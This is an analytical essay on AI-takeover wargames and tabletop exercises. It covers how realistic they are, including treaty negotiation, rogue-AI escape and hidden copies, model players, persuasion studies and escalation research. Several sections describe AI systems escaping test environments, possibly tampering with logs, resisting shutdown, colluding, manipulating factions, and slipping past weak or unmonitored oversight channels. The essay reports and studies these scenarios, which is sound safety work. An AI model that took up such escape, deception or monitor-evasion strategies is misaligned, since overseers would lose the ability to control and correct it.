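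The time limit is less unrealistic than it looks. If a half-hour round represents three months, ten minutes of negotiation represent one month. The bigger problem is that players don't need to design inspections, translate a text or find out whether their own agencies can carry out what they have promised. Nobody plays Congress in Intelligence Rising or in Robot Insurgency. At The Curve, one person played NATO and the other American allies, and kept joking about how irrelevant those countries had made themselves. When one player speaks for a whole alliance, that player can accept a deal without having to get its members to agree.

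Suppose a lasting pause requires four things: the leaders agree, inspectors can detect cheating, the legislature and the next government keep to the deal, and allies and outside companies go along with it. If each has a 70% chance, given that the ones before it have succeeded, the pause has about a 24% chance. A game that ends once the leaders have agreed would make it look like 70%. (These numbers are invented too, and a president who badly wanted a pause could improve the later ones.)

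Agreement between the leaders may be much less likely than in the games. Shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington on 24 September, Palmer (2026), in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, considered the prospects for joint safety measures dim because the two have fundamentally different ideas about the technology and how to regulate it. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warned that the race between the two countries could drive humanity "off a cliff". They saw mutual distrust as the obstacle to agreement, and this is hard to reproduce among players who have socialised with each other.

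The games are more realistic about what happens after countries reach an agreement. Players learn from examples such as the Singapore Agreement and the secret projects on smuggled chips that a promise is not enough. But they may wrongly conclude that a promise is easy to get, and that a government can therefore wait until the danger is obvious to seek one.

Players in the Plan A games start with an informal deal because the organisers want to find out how such a deal could work or fail, and most of the afternoon would be wasted if the two sides never reached one. The results therefore apply only to a world in which the deal exists. Suppose that 80% of Plan A games ended well. The plan's own advocates give the deal a 5% to 20% chance of happening, so good endings of this kind would add between 4 and 16 percentage points to humanity's chances of survival. That would be a reason to work for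 the deal, but it wouldn't mean that survival was likely.

In the ordinary games, players agree quickly mostly because they are all in the same room. Organisers could seat the delegations apart, limit them to a few written messages per round, and require a separate player to ratify whatever the leaders sign. These changes would take too much time for a two-hour exercise, but they would probably be worthwhile in a five-hour game meant to inform forecasts.

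### Players who came to talk about AI

Most of the former officials in RAND's exercises had spent at least five years in senior positions, and some had been deputy secretaries. The researchers chose both policymakers with technical knowledge of AI and others who were only interested in it, because they expected a similar mix to make policy in a real crisis.

Players with government experience can help show what a government would need, because someone who knows how the Treasury works will notice a missing capability that a student would overlook. But these players had come to an exercise in a series called Day After AGI, so when machines started attacking people in Los Angeles, a rogue AI was an obvious suspect. An ordinary committee without that cue might spend the first week investigating whether China, Russia or a faulty software update was responsible.

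Players also have to pay attention to AI, because nearly everything in these games concerns it and nobody has an election to fight or a budget to pass. A president can be distracted, as the one at The Curve was, but the distraction is usually part of the same story. Outside a game, a warning may get only a few days of headlines. In 2026, the disclosures about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models led to calls for regulation. But The Straits Times noted that in September, just after an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over fears that AI could escape human control, Trump and some of his key allies still opposed drastic curbs.

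One player also often represents a large group, which makes the group look more united than it is. People in the real AI safety field disagree about how dangerous AI is, whether to pause and whom to trust in government, so a president who asked them for advice would get several incompatible answers. In the game, the president gets one answer, which may be wrong, but nobody has to choose between experts, and the field's members can't lose an argument by contradicting each other in public.

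The game that resembled Plan A assumed that the US government is capable, which Robot Insurgency does not. This was a fair way to explore what competence would achieve, but the humans won because of it. Given the AIs' easy victory in "Optimal China", anyone who cites the humans' win should also mention the assumption.

Players who know about AI can help design a response to a takeover, but their play is a misleading guide to how officials would respond. RAND could measure some of the effect of that knowledge by running the same opening attack with officials who have never worked on AI. The invitation would describe an exercise about an unspecified national emergency and not mention AGI. Notetakers would record how long it took for someone to suggest that no human was behind the attack.

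## Which precautions and obstacles do the games leave out?

The players in a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027* included well-known AI thinkers and senior figures from government. When the AI openly went rogue, they shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, as many people hope governments would do after a warning shot, but they still lost. According to David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who took part, the lockdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers.

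The players largely agreed afterwards that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and expand its power, perhaps by manipulating people, by hacking, or by some method none of them had thought of. Krueger doesn't describe anyone playing this out. The loss was the group's judgement of what would have happened, so anyone who thinks these games make takeover too easy could fairly ask for it to be played out.

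### Could one surviving copy win?

The players were right to worry about a single copy. In an online comment, Krueger wrote that people can't stop a rogue AI that is already loose from improving itself or taking over unless they find or contain every copy. Suppose there are 20 copies and searchers have a 95% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, they find all 20 only 36% of the time. (In practice, one captured copy might lead them to the others.)

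Krueger made the same point about a real incident. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in 2026, he asked whether their weights had left the server, and argued that the company should have to show with very high confidence that they hadn't. He wasn't sure the logs could be trusted, since the models might have tampered with them.

But a surviving copy still needs hardware to win. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, a commentary on the scenario, points out that Agent-2 sounds so expensive to run that it could copy itself to only a few servers, whose administrators would surely notice. After a worldwide shutdown, even fewer suitable machines would be running, and each would be more conspicuous.

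Suppose the developer had been running 100,000 copies of the AI, and the escaped AI has enough hardware for ten. Work that took the developer's copies one day would take the escaped AI about 27 years. It would be as clever as before, but it could hardly do the research needed to make itself cleverer. It would have to rely on methods that need little computing power, such as winning over a few people, stealing money, or waiting.

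An escaped AI might do very well by waiting, because people will want to restart their data centres. It is most dangerous when they do, especially if it has had months to plant flaws in the software they will use. Another round could have tested whether the players would search for copies of the AI and check the hardware before restarting. Krueger recalls that the players acted as though they had unlimited time to build better AI.

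He also noticed that the shutdown had a drawback, because the players had unplugged every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. If a government shuts down all the AIs it knows about but misses one, that one becomes the most capable AI in the world.

Krueger suspects that any AIs left running to fight the rogue one would have to be about as clever as it is and free to act at its speed, so the humans might have to let them run the whole defence. In this game, other AIs trained in similar ways to the rogue one might have had the same fault. The players could have kept some older, weaker models running under close supervision to search networks for copies of the rogue AI. That might not have been enough, but it seems better than searching by hand.

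The game may also have made the humans' task unrealistically easy, since a worldwide shutdown within months would be remarkably fast. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project itself acknowledges that many of the systems needed to verify such a halt don't exist yet.

### Precautions that a player has to think of

Real companies have safeguards that run without anyone having to think about them, but in a free-form game a safeguard usually exists only if a player remembers to ask for it and the facilitator agrees that it works. One participant in an AI Futures game, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wished the simulation responded accurately to players' creative strategies and felt the game master had time only for quick, ad hoc decisions.

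In at least one version of the game, players can't prevent the theft of an AI's weights by investing in security. According to a Meetup notice for a European session, that version starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen its weights. It is defensible to assume the theft, and in Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, the interviewer found the idea more compelling if people at the companies believed China had already infiltrated them. But anyone using the game to judge whether better security would help needs a version that starts before the theft.

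A newer version starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. The announcement for the Montréal AI safety, ethics, and governance community's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* includes the leading company's safety team in the company role, alongside its leadership, so at least someone has the job of asking for precautions.

By late 2026, such a player could have asked for quite a few precautions just by copying what AI companies already did. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) states that the company monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its models took unintended actions on real websites. It also runs monitors based on tools that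 translate a model's internal activity into text, although its interpretability team wrote in December that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Even a weak monitor can matter if the AI has to get past it many times. If a monitor catches only 5% of forbidden actions and an AI needs 30 of them to prepare its escape, the AI's chance of finishing undetected is 0.95^30, or about 21%. A game that settles the whole escape with one roll at even odds gives the AI more than twice that chance. After an escape, humans searching for 20 copies of the AI face a similar problem, because they have to find every one.

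The calculation fails if the AI finds a channel that nobody monitors. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents. A realistic game would therefore include monitoring but hide its weaknesses from the company's player, perhaps on a card that the AI player can spend resources to read.

The games also simplify release, since the company's player can put a model on the market with one sentence. A real company can offer the model to a few customers first, withhold its most dangerous abilities, and give software firms time to repair the flaws the model finds. Releasing in stages also gives the company chances to change course, which a player who has announced a release doesn't get.

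The games also leave out plans for what to do when something goes wrong. The American officials in RAND's exercise wanted playbooks because they had none, and the RAND sessions in Europe began without an agreed threshold for a national crisis. A facilitator could give players a short plan at the start, naming who can order a shutdown and which data centres to isolate first, so that even if they lose, they learn more than that improvising is hard.

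It would be a mistake to add every safeguard a company advertises, though, because companies under pressure may drop safeguards, as players do. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers who disagree sharply about AI's long-term future agreed that current AIs should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. Players already know this rule, but they keep handing over such control because they fear that a rival will.

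### Chips, power stations and better defences

Until robots can run power stations and make new chips, an AI that kills the humans who do this work also shuts itself down. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the AI attacks only in mid-2030, after it has covered prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. A game that stops once the AI has won over the important humans leaves out the work of replacing human labor.

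These obstacles do little against an AI that rules through people, because those people keep the power stations running. They matter most for a violent takeover. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized that part of *AI 2027* in a July 2025 essay. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republishes the essay and answers it point by point.

Buterin's main objection is that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

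The scenario's AI kills most people with engineered diseases that spread quietly before a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A disease that each infected person would otherwise pass to 15 others would then die out, because each would infect fewer than one other person. Constant genetic sequencing of samples from the environment could also reveal a new disease before the AI triggered it.

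Buterin is similarly hopeful about cybersecurity. An attacker with a superhuman bug-finder can break into a lot of software at first, but once developers have equally good tools, they can find the bugs before releasing the code. Although these defenses don't guarantee a clean human victory, Buterin thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position to lose.

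Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single decisive strike. But he asked who would build the defences. In the scenario the best AIs are all misaligned and work together, so they could neglect the defences that would stop them while making a show of funding others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, asked why, if defence keeps up with attack, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

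Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that neglecting a defence is risky for the AI. A company could ask human experts to list the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, its developers might become suspicious and retrain it. Kokotajlo doubted that the company would agree on what the omission meant, though he accepted that things would be different if everyone there distrusted the AI and wanted the defences.

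Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind a friendly AI could be and still help defend against a takeover. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lag would be fatal during rapid progress. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of each other, but even then he expected that making an AI trustworthy would take longer than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lag might be fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. If Davidson is right, merging all the American AI projects, as players did at The Curve, removes a possible defender.

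Rival AIs are an obstacle to takeover only if they don't join forces. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, expected several misaligned superintelligences to be able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson saw no reason for them to deal only with each other, since any one of them could betray the rest to the humans, who can back their promises with courts and contracts. *AI 2027 Response*, a separate commentary, also doubts that two AIs could enforce a bargain when a few months' lead in capability might make one far more powerful than the other.

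Buterin's criticism of the disease figures and the spray concerns details of one story, so it doesn't apply to a game in which the AI player never attacks anyone. His complaint that defences stand still applies even there, because usually nobody plays hospitals, electricity companies or software firms. Unless the government's player thinks to improve their defences, the AI faces much the same defences in the last round as in the first. A facilitator could let these defences improve every round too, and roll dice to see which ones the AI has secretly sabotaged.

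### "Normal technology" and who adopts it first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, but think people can stop an AI from turning them into dangerous amounts of power.

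Their methods mostly come from ordinary engineering. An operator can give an AI only the access it needs for its task ("least privilege") and make its actions reversible. Circuit breakers can halt it automatically when it crosses a set threshold. Simpler and more reliable AIs can supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of having a human approve every action, because either the human ends up approving actions without properly checking them or the company loses to a less careful competitor.

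Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised prediction software, but a study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

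The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AIs are close to human level, because it gives developers more time. If AIs become much cleverer than that, the group thinks developers need to act like an intelligence agency, which has good computer security but still checks whether its employees are spies.

How much of this applies to the games depends on when the AI becomes very capable. In the joint statement for Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful if AI matches top humans at almost everything within a decade. Their argument is therefore mainly a reason to doubt the game's opening briefing. Someone who accepts the briefing can't use the whole argument to show that the AI should struggle, though the controls would still be worth having in the early rounds.

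### How persuasive could an AI be?

Persuasion lets an AI avoid most of the physical obstacles, and AI players have relied on it heavily. It worked very well in "Optimal China", but one participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

They think we can learn little about this from existing tests because the participants have little to lose. People in one set of tests had far less at stake than a president who gives an AI control of the army: some only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others risked giving a £20 bonus to charity.

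One player at The Curve found it absurd that humans could already be near the limit of persuasion, since an AI could copy the best human persuaders and then improve on them. The AI Futures Project adds that someone who had met only the people of one village wouldn't have predicted Ronald Reagan, so the most persuasive person we know of is a poor guide to what is possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also covered forecasting world events, where AI has improved quickly. In a Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. The tie doesn't refute the prediction, but it makes it seem less safe to assume that AI won't surpass humans, in persuasion as well as forecasting.

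The best evidence on persuasion comes from large experiments on political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given better instructions. Both methods increased persuasiveness more than tailoring the arguments to the listener did. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

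So a developer can make an AI noticeably more persuasive without making it much cleverer, which supports the games' treatment of persuasion. But changing somebody's opinion in a short conversation is much easier than getting a government to give up power, and in public life rivals, journalists and advisers argue back. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, noted in September 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened.

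However, the AI in "Optimal China" didn't necessarily have to persuade anyone to act against their own interests. If its advice really helped each faction against the others, each client could be better off with the AI than without it, even though all of them together were worse off. This strategy could work even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is correct.

Buterin proposes countering a persuasive AI with a second AI that works for the listener and points out manipulation. The second AI could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the persuader. Kokotajlo objects that in his scenario nobody has a trustworthy AI that is anywhere near good enough. A game could test both views by giving the president a second adviser with its own alignment roll. If the two advisers disagreed, the president would know that at least one of them was wrong.

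### How fast should the calendar move?

Almost every precaution takes time, so the speed of the game's calendar affects all of them. In the version the Meetup notice describes, each ten-minute turn covers a month. "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, which at that pace would give the humans an hour and a half of playing time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". A hardware breakthrough could speed AI up, but strict regulation or a collapse of civilisation could slow it down by much more. The most likely single scenario may therefore be that humans lose control at the end of 2027, even though the median date is around 2030 or 2031. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors told Asterisk that their median dates for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything were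 2030, 2033 and 2035.

They have also checked their forecast against events and found that things had been moving about 65% as fast as predicted, according to Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI. At that rate, nine months of the scenario would take about fourteen. The newsletter also reports that AI was speeding up its own development only 17% as much as forecast.

AI's share of research has since grown quickly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training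 runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

To compare these figures with the scenario's research multiplier, suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. With *s* at 26%, the multiplier is 1.35. AI would have to do a third of the work to reach 1.5, the multiplier *AI 2027* expected in early 2026. It would have to do two thirds to reach 3, the scenario's figure for January 2027, and nine tenths to reach 10.

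By this rough measure, Anthropic was still somewhat behind the scenario in August 2026. The estimate could be too low, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, and Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code by September. It could be too high if much of what Claude led was extra work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. OpenAI's percentage can't go into the formula because it counts successes on tasks people chose to hand over, not a share of all research.

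The games' timeline therefore looks too fast for 2026 but not absurd for later years. A share that rises from under 1% to 26% in six months could reach two thirds fairly soon, or it could stall on the kinds of work where agents still fail three times out of four. The designers already roll dice to set the AI's goals because nobody knows what those goals will be, and they could roll for the pace of progress for the same reason. If the roll gave slow progress, the safety team would have time to test each model and software firms would have time to fix their code, but an AI adviser would also have more time to make itself indispensable.

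## Can language models play the roles better than people?

A five-hour game with a dozen experts produces one ending. To find out whether a change in the rules mattered, organisers would have to play the same scenario dozens of times, and few experts would come back for that. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play all those games overnight for little money, and using them would also put an actual AI in the AI's role.

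The AI Futures Project wanted to use language models to bring its wargame to a larger public. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* (2025), the group advertised for a developer to build an online version. Language models could play the other characters, so nobody would have to facilitate, and the group hoped that millions of people would eventually play. In early December 2026 there was no sign of a release.

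### How a game with model players works

Snow Globe, an open-source program from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, is a fairly typical example (Hogan and Brennen, 2024, *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*). A designer writes a scenario and, for each player, a persona describing the character's point of view. Every turn, the program sends the model the player's persona, the history of the game so far, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The model answers in ordinary prose.

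A model acting as "control" then adjudicates by combining all the players' plans into one account of the next month or year. If the designer adds "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions, the account also contains events that nobody ordered, such as riots. The account is added to the history, and the next turn begins.

The program can give each player a separate history, so a designer could easily put the result of an alignment roll in the AI's prompt without showing it to the other players. A person can take over any role, including control. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project with the CIA in which people play with or against simulated characters.

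Snow Globe takes less than a minute to play a short exercise that takes people twenty minutes or more. Hogan and Brennen used that speed to play a dispute between two invented countries 60 times, with 20 games for each pairing of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 game with two "doves", who wanted to avoid war at all costs, in 4 games with one dove and one hawk, and in 14 games with two hawks.

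Adjudication is harder to trust. Control sometimes made up plans that the players had never proposed. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. In a takeover game, the same model might write the AI's speech to the president and then rule that the president was convinced. Human facilitators have biases too, but the players can argue with them afterwards.

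### 214 experts and three models

The main comparison with human experts, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), is now two years old. It involved 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, divided into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first recommended when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. As in RAND's exercises, the second briefing didn't depend on what a team had recommended in the first move.

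The researchers gave the same material to three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). For each game, one model wrote the discussion among all six members of a team and then the team's decisions. They ran each set-up 80 times.

The game offered 21 possible actions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the weakest model matched the experts best on this measure. But a comparison with only 48 human teams can easily miss a real difference, so these counts probably overstate how closely all three models matched the experts. The experts and all three models did respond to whether China was trying to escalate.

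All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. Oddly, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

In the simulated discussions, characters made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to one another, even when prompted to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Longer discussions made the decisions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about as aggressive as the experts', but also made all the models choose too many actions.

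The researchers also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, but this made no significant difference to what any of the models chose. If that were true of models in general, they would be useless for a takeover game, because a chief executive who feared AI would act just like one who didn't, and the AI's hidden card would have no effect.

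Giving language models different personas can change how they play. The hawks and doves in Snow Globe behaved differently, perhaps because their personas stated a goal and each leader had a separate prompt. Newer models can also respond strongly to a persona. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), models played companies racing to develop AI. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it took the unsafe option 6% of the time with a cautious persona and 63% with a risk-loving one.

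### Models vary less than people

Pham and colleagues used a race simple enough for models and people to be compared directly. In each round, two companies secretly choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earns more points in that round. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front wins 100 points, or 50 if they tie. But a winner is more likely to lose everything the larger the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe.

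If both companies always play Safe, each can expect 59 points. If both always play Unsafe, each can expect about 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 7 when it is 90%. A company that plays Safe while its rival plays Unsafe ends up with about 5, so even at 90% it does slightly better by playing Unsafe too. The same trap leads company leaders to delegate to AIs they don't trust.

Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time, and the Gemini models between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but the average doesn't show how people differ. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven patterns of play, people's games covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

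Suppose one AI company leader in ten would race no matter what. There is then a 41% chance that at least one of five companies has such a leader, and one may be enough to start everyone racing. A language model that always plays the typical leader would never start a race this way. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions would capture how weird people are.

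Designers can add variety by assigning personas, but they then have to decide how many leaders are reckless, which is one thing they might have hoped to learn from the game.

A model may also lose track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among those they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The larger models probably do better, though Pham and colleagues didn't run the same test on them. In a long takeover game, a model playing the president could still give a fluent speech after losing track of the fact that China had stolen the weights.

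*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with groups of American students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

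The fall in agreement is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Part of it arises because one of the four simulations, about a wildfire, produced the most agreement but had only one round, so it doesn't count toward the later rounds. More importantly, we don't know how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. If two human groups would match only 35% of the time, a model that matches 33% of the time is doing about as well as a second group would.

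### Where does the aggression come from?

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models it studied escalated simulated conflicts, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. The models bluffed, reasoned about their opponents' beliefs, and never chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Deadlines made a large difference. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Announcing how many rounds are left in a takeover game could have a similar effect.

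But George Mason University's National Security Institute saw the opposite in a December 2023 game about a Taiwan crisis, adapted from a Stanford scenario. Jaffer and Jones (2024) report in *Artificial Instinct* that a committee of people threatened force and used offensive cyber operations, while GPT-4, playing the same committee, kept seeking talks. China, played by people both times, backed down against the human committee but attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups when it faced GPT-4. This was one game, and the players for China had not been fully separated from the human committee, so GPT-4's caution may not have caused the attack.

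In the institute's next game, in November 2025, fifteen military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the crisis, which begins when Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The prompt told the model to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of Russian institutions, with points subtracted for the risk of escalation. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

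The model was a capable opponent as Russia. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The allies split over whether to keep pressing Russia. But the model got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and it justified a "safety zone" with a treaty that doesn't provide for one.

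Four experts on Russia reviewed the moves. They and the NATO players found the model's Russia too rational, with none of the nuclear threats, personal pressure between leaders or sudden overreactions they would expect from the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but contained little about how Putin makes decisions.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed the prompt more directly. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. When the players set their own agendas, they found ways to avoid war, even after Red received tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also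 differed from Payne's in letting players write any move, so they can't say which difference kept their first games peaceful.

If objectives do drive escalation, that matters a lot for a takeover game, because the AI's hidden card assigns it an objective. A model assigned the objective of seeking power will probably seek it. The game can then show which plans the model produces, but not whether it would have sought power without the card.

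### Four companies, each played by its own model

In May 2026 a small team released a simulation of the race to AGI in which Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year. The companies exchange short messages, then choose up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying their government or weakening a competitor. Panels of three models check the moves and score the results.

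The team ran dozens of three-year games. News of a breakthrough in alignment made the companies more open, while partial nationalisation made them hoard resources. Games with more messages between companies scored higher on world prosperity. But the companies always told each other the truth, so the games can't show whether talking would still help if they could lie.

The scoring rules had a large effect here too. When the team gave more weight to resources, the models bought more chips, and when it gave more weight to alignment, they showed more restraint. The judges came from the same model families as three of the four players, the exception being DeepSeek.

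Having Claude play Anthropic is less realistic than it sounds, because Anthropic trains Claude to be a useful assistant, not to imitate the company's executives. The DeepSeek model kept making its company more transparent and democratic, contrary to the values in its instructions, which suggests that a model's own habits may affect how it plays a role. The team thought the simulation's design might also have encouraged this. None of the seven actions lets a company test a model, delay it or hand decisions to it, and no AI in the game can rebel, so the simulation covers the race but not a takeover.

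### What model players could add to takeover games

Language models could already help with some of the weaknesses of the human games. They could play roles that usually go unfilled, such as Congress, hospitals and software firms. They could also assist the overstretched person who plays the AI. In the first George Mason game, GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans and a publicity campaign that the human committee had not considered, and its members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas. People playing the AI have tended to overlook ways to resist a shutdown, which a model could list for them.

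Repeated runs are most useful for testing the rules. A designer could run a thousand games at the usual pace and a thousand at half speed, and see whether humans survive more often in the slower ones. If the result hardly changes, the designer may have little reason to debate the pace before the next session with people.

The survival rate is much less informative. Two thousand games between Snow Globe's hawks would estimate their rate of armed conflict to within about 2 percentage points, but replacing the hawks with doves moved that rate from 70% to 5%. More runs give a more precise measure of how a model plays a part under a particular prompt, but they don't show which prompt describes the real president. Matlin argues that no game with language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the game is safe to use for that purpose.

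Before using models to infer how governments would act, researchers would need to give several groups of officials the same crisis and measure how much the groups' choices differ. The models should reproduce that range, including the unusual groups, and their choices should hold when the prompt is reworded. Researchers could then have models play the parties in real disputes that began after the models' training ended, and record the predictions before the outcomes are known. Green and Armstrong tested human role-players against real decisions in much the same way.

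Inferring how the model itself would act is harder, because it has been told to play a character and may treat the game as fiction. It may also recognise that it is being tested, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) is about this problem. Researchers could leave out the card and the objective, give the model tools that appear to have real effects, and see whether it still tries to gain power. AI companies could also compare how their models behave in games with records of what they do at work. If the models that grab resources in games also get around restrictions more often in ordinary use, the games would be measuring a tendency that exists outside them. Researchers would then have to check whether the link holds for the next generation of models, since the AI in a takeover game is always more capable than any model available to play it.

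## How much can the results of such games show?

People use takeover games to find possibilities nobody had thought of, to rehearse a response, to change players' minds, and to predict what will happen. A game can be very good for one of these purposes and useless for another, because each needs different evidence.

Identifying a possibility takes less evidence than any other use of these games. One game in which an AI gained power by advising both sides of a quarrel was enough to add that route to the list of possibilities, even if the facilitator was generous. Somebody then has to check outside the game whether it could really happen. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls this kind of knowledge "indicative". Rubel thinks games can point to possible causes and effects but can't prove anything about them.

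Some of a game's findings are easy to check. In a homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state's emergency agency learned that it would get federal help in a disaster only if it formally requested it. This was true however unrealistic the scenario was. When RAND's players wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug first, officials could find out the next morning whether the government had one.

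A rehearsal is useful if the people who took part do better later. To test this, organisers could give a new crisis to officials who had played before and to similar officials who hadn't, and compare how quickly each group called the right people. There seems to be no published comparison like this for takeover games. But a rehearsal can expose real problems even though the crisis is invented. The European officials who argued about what counts as a national crisis had no agreed answer outside the game either.

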